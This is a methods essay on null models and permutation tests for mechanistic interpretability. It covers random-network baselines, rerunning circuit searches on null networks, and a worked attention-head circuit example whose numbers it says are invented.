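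Many researchers leave out the added ones and divide the number of high null scores by B. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, calculated that this raises the false positive rate of a test from the intended 5 percent to 9.5 percent with 20 draws and 5.9 percent with 100. The shortcut can also produce p-values of exactly zero, which no correction for multiple tests can fix. In their example, a study that makes 1,000 random draws for each of 30,000 genes would report about 30 such zeros even if no gene had any effect.

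The same problem arises when researchers test every attention head in a model. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so dividing the threshold by the number of tests, the simplest correction, lowers it from 0.05 to about 0.00035. Reaching a p-value that low would take at least 2,879 null networks. Comparing only the highest head score from each network requires fewer null networks, because it is a single test.

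### A catalog of null models

A small p-value shows only that the chosen null family doesn't account for the score. The conclusions a researcher can draw depend on which properties the null networks share with the trained one.

| Control | What it preserves | What it destroys | What it rules out if the real result is clearly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained checkpoint | Architecture and the exact starting weights | Everything training changed | The starting network was enough |
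| Fresh draw matched to trained weight statistics | Architecture and the mean and variance of each weight matrix | The starting weights and the learned pattern | Weights of the right size were enough |
| Permuted weights (reset network) | The exact values in each matrix | How the weights fit together | The mix of large and small weights was enough |
| Random blocks with trained embeddings | What the model learned about single tokens | Learned attention and MLP weights | Embeddings and random mixing were enough |
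| One randomized block | All other trained weights | What the block learned, and the code that later layers expect | With a retrained adapter, any random block would have done |
| Random rotation of activations | Lengths, angles and all linearly readable information | Alignment with individual units | Arbitrary directions fit as well as single units |
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | The link between inputs and the property | The method could fit any labels |
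| Partly trained checkpoint | The starting weights and early learning | Later learning | The structure was complete before the behavior appeared |
| Random circuit matched in size and depth | The trained network and the number of parts in each layer | The choice of parts | Any similar set of parts would have done |

Controls that use shuffled labels, rotations or random circuits all keep the trained weights, so they can't show whether training produced the structure. In the experiment on locating a disturbed sentence, for example, the shuffled-label control showed that the probe was not just memorizing, but only the untrained network showed how much a probe could read before the network had learned anything.

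Permutation works as a null model only if it breaks the network's function. Reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function exactly the same, so it tests whether an explanation depends on the arbitrary order of the units. A good explanation should stay the same. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) used this control in a study where Claude Opus 5.5 read the weights of small networks as text and had to work out what each network was trained to do. The control was almost trivial for the model to pass.

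A rotation is similarly uninformative about most linear probes, because a probe can learn weights rotated to match. It is useful for testing claims that single units are special, which fail if a search finds as many meaningful features along random directions as along the network's units.

Random circuits should match the real one in depth because the output may depend more on heads in some layers than in others. They should also be able to carry a signal from input to output. If a random set keeps 2 percent of a network's edges, any particular three-edge path has only an eight in a million chance of surviving, so such sets may fail because they contain too few complete paths. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by building their random circuits from complete paths between the embeddings and the output.

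### Rerunning the search on every null network

The salmon paper also warns against selecting voxels because they correlate strongly with something and then reporting the strength of that correlation in those voxels. The selection favors voxels where noise happened to raise the correlation, so the reported strength is too high. Circuit searches create the same bias when researchers compare a selected circuit with unselected ones.

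Suppose a search compares 1,000 candidate circuits in a network that has no relevant mechanism. Their scores vary by chance around 50, with a standard deviation of 5, so the best one will score about 66. If we score the same heads in 20 other random networks, they will average 50, and the test will almost certainly give p = 0.048. If we instead rerun the search in each of the 20 networks, the best circuit in each will also score about 66, and the apparent effect will disappear.

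The rerun has to include every choice that could have raised the original score. If the researcher tried five types of ablation and reported the best result, they have to do the same for each null network. Testing the selected circuit on new prompts cannot replace the rerun, because supermasks also perform well on new examples.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that many null models require little compute. Rotating activations, shuffling labels or re-randomizing one block takes about one pass through the model or less, and none of these requires retraining the model. But comparing a circuit search against 20 null networks means running 20 more searches, which can take substantial compute.

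A p-value also doesn't measure the size of the effect. With 20 null networks, a trained network that scores higher than all of them gets p = 0.048 whether the margin is 1 point or 40. Researchers should therefore report the increment over the null and its uncertainty, which comes from the choice of prompts, the random draw of null networks and, if they trained several models, differences between training runs. Reporting the number of standard deviations isn't enough, because a small gain can still be many standard deviations, as in the place-name experiment.

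### A worked design for an attention-head circuit

Suppose a researcher claims that a circuit of ten attention heads makes a model choose the right verb in sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are". The model has 12 layers with eight heads each. It chooses the right verb in 96 percent of sentences, while guessing would be right in 50 percent. The researcher selected the ten heads with a search based on accuracy. With all other heads mean-ablated, the circuit chooses the right verb in 90 percent of 1,000 new sentences. The numbers in this example are invented.

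The first control compares the circuit with 100 random sets of ten heads, each with the circuit's number of heads per layer. The random sets average 58 percent, and the best reaches 74 percent. None matches the circuit, so p = 1/101, or 0.010. The search therefore found heads that matter more in this model than random heads from the same layers. If 20 of the random sets had reached 90 percent, p would have been 21/101, or 0.21, and the circuit would have been one of many that work about equally well.

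Next, the researcher makes 20 reset networks by permuting the model's attention and MLP weights while keeping the trained embeddings, then reruns the whole search on each network. The resulting circuits average 63 percent on the new sentences, with a standard deviation of 4 points and a maximum of 71 percent. Again, none matches the original, so p = 1/21, or 0.048.

The increment is 90 − 63 = 27 points. The average over the reset networks has a standard error of 4/√20, or 0.9 points, and the circuit's accuracy on 1,000 sentences has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Together they give a 95 percent interval of roughly 24 to 30 points. This interval accounts for variation in the choice of sentences and permutations, but not for variation between training runs.

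The researcher also scores the reset networks with every head ablated, and they average 60 percent. Most of their advantage over guessing therefore comes from the embeddings and other remaining components, and the search added only about 3 points. If the searches had instead reached 88 percent, selection alone could have produced a circuit nearly as accurate as the claimed one, and the claimed circuit's accuracy would not have been evidence that training built it.

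These two controls can also disagree. If the circuit had beaten the reset networks but not the random heads, the model would probably have learned the behavior in many redundant parts. If it had beaten the random heads but not the reset networks, the search would have been good at finding useful combinations whether or not the network had learned them.

The last control tests whether the learned weights in layer 6's attention block matter. The researcher chooses this layer because it contains four of the ten heads, and replaces the block's trained weights with random ones that have the same mean and variance. A small linear adapter, the only part trained in this control, maps the random block's output into a form the later layers can use. The accuracies below are averages over several random draws.

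| What supplies the block's output | Accuracy | What a score near 96 percent would have meant |
|---|---|---|
| The trained block | 96% | (This is the intact model) |
| The random block, with no adapter | 55% | The model doesn't need this block's learned weights |
| The least damaging constant | 60% | The model doesn't need any information from this block |
| An adapter on the block's input | 61% | The information is already at this position, so attention doesn't have to bring it there |
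| An adapter on the random block's output | 64% | Random attention brings the information, and training only determines how the block encodes it |

The comparison with a constant matters because an adapter can also improve accuracy by suppressing harmful output. Here, the adapter recovers only 4 points more than the constant. The random block therefore supplies little that a linear adapter can use, much less than the trained block does. If the adapter had reached 96 percent, the researcher would have needed to check that it had not learned to choose the verb itself, for example by training it with shuffled labels.

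Together, these results would support the claim that the model learned something specific in these heads, including those in layer 6, but would not establish which algorithm the heads carry out. Running the search on partly trained checkpoints would further test the claim. If the circuit's accuracy rose when the model began to choose verbs correctly, that would fit the claim, while a circuit that scored 90 percent before then would suggest that the search's selection of heads produced the high score.

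### Objections to random baselines

Comparing a trained network with a random one separates what training added from what was already there. The comparison can do this even if the random network is not a "no mechanism" condition. Random networks do compute things, and some small ones even compute a logic gate, so a positive result on one is not always an error. A random baseline is not the right test for claims about how a network computes something that don't also claim it learned to do so. The Dead Salmons paper also exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

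A fully random network may also be too easy a control to beat. In Kundu's study, Claude correctly identified all ten untrained networks, partly from clues such as biases of exactly zero and the scale of the weights, but its answers about trained networks were much less reliable. Asked which language three small text models had learned, it answered "English" in all 15 runs, although only five of those runs used the English model. In another test, the padded networks happened to have the same numbers of inputs and outputs as a benchmark called LunarLander, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 runs. Networks trained on other tasks exposed this guessing, which the untrained networks could not do.

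Null models that are harder to beat help separate learned mechanisms from surviving structure. One such model draws random weights at the same scale as the trained weights, and a reset network also keeps the unusually large weights. For language tasks, keeping the trained embeddings makes the null model even harder to beat. No single null model is the hardest for every method, so it makes sense to choose the one that preserves the most plausible alternative explanation.

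A more serious concern is that subtracting the null score can hide structure that the trained network uses. Trained image classifiers can rely on layers that still have their initial random weights. A probe might score 70 percent on such a layer both before and after training, giving an increment of zero, even though only the trained network depends on that information. The scores could also match because training replaced the original structure with something the probe reads equally well. Researchers should therefore report both scores as well as the difference. The increment is evidence about what training added, but showing what the network uses requires interventions such as ablation.

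Finally, passing the test does not make an explanation unique. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) studied a small transformer that distinguishes sprays of particles produced by top quarks from other sprays. They used zero ablation to select six of its 16 attention heads, then compared this circuit with 200 random sets of six. The full model had an AUC of 0.979, the selected circuit 0.953 and the random sets 0.869 on average, where guessing would give 0.5.

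Eight of the random sets did at least as well as the circuit, so the formula gives p = 9/201, or 0.045, which is significant at the 5 percent level. But there are 8,008 possible sets of six heads from 16, and if the sample is representative, about 320 of them do at least as well as the circuit. Rai and Ganguly acknowledge that their circuit is not uniquely good and suggest that the model is partly redundant. They prefer this circuit because it also has a clear interpretation, with an early source of information, relays in the middle and a late head that reads the result.

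The Dead Salmons paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, or at least describing the range, instead of picking one. Adding new kinds of intervention can eliminate some of these explanations. Dropping difficult tests can't make a perfect explanation unique, because any explanation that passes all the tests also passes a subset of them. Limiting the search to a few candidates can leave only one that fits, but its uniqueness is then an assumption of the study.

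### How often researchers run these controls

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Morcos and Leavitt considered the lack of clear, falsifiable hypotheses the main obstacle to reliable interpretability work. They counted the failure to specify what a null result would look like as part of this problem, and cited earlier findings that many saliency studies had no clear baseline. There seems to be no systematic count of how often researchers run such controls now, but a few recent studies give some indication.

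In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for circuits that help four language models decide whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. Each circuit's faithfulness was 86 to 94 points higher than that of random edges from the same model. They repeated the search on three samples of sentences and found largely the same edges, with overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means identical. Their other checks covered necessity and transfer to related tasks. None of the reported checks ran the search on a network with random weights, so the results show that the edges matter in the trained models but not how well the search would do on an untrained one.

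The high overlap is also weak evidence that a circuit describes the behavior in general, because all the sentences followed the same template. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a 2025 study that used the same search method and found that circuits changed markedly when the researchers paraphrased the prompts.

Rai and Ganguly's random sets also come from inside the trained model. They trained the model with five random seeds, found the same six heads at the top each time, and take this as evidence that the circuit doesn't depend on the initialization. But heads in the same layer are interchangeable before training, so independent initializations should give the important roles to differently numbered heads. Even if every run used the same number of heads in each layer, a second run's head numbers would match the first's by chance only once in 96 times. The runs may therefore have shared their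 initial weights, in which case their agreement can't rule out an effect of initialization.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that most circuit analysis covers a single model and often a single checkpoint. As an exception, they cite Tigges and colleagues (2024), who found that high-level mechanisms were consistent across checkpoints and model sizes.

Some newer work routinely includes controls. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and using circuits, includes case studies that compare circuit-based choices with matched baselines and report where the circuits offer no advantage. Kundu added untrained networks as controls when replicating a study that had reported none, and wrote the grading rules before each experiment began. The whole replication took 193 runs and cost $83 in model usage fees, so cost is not a good reason to leave out such controls,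 at least for small networks.
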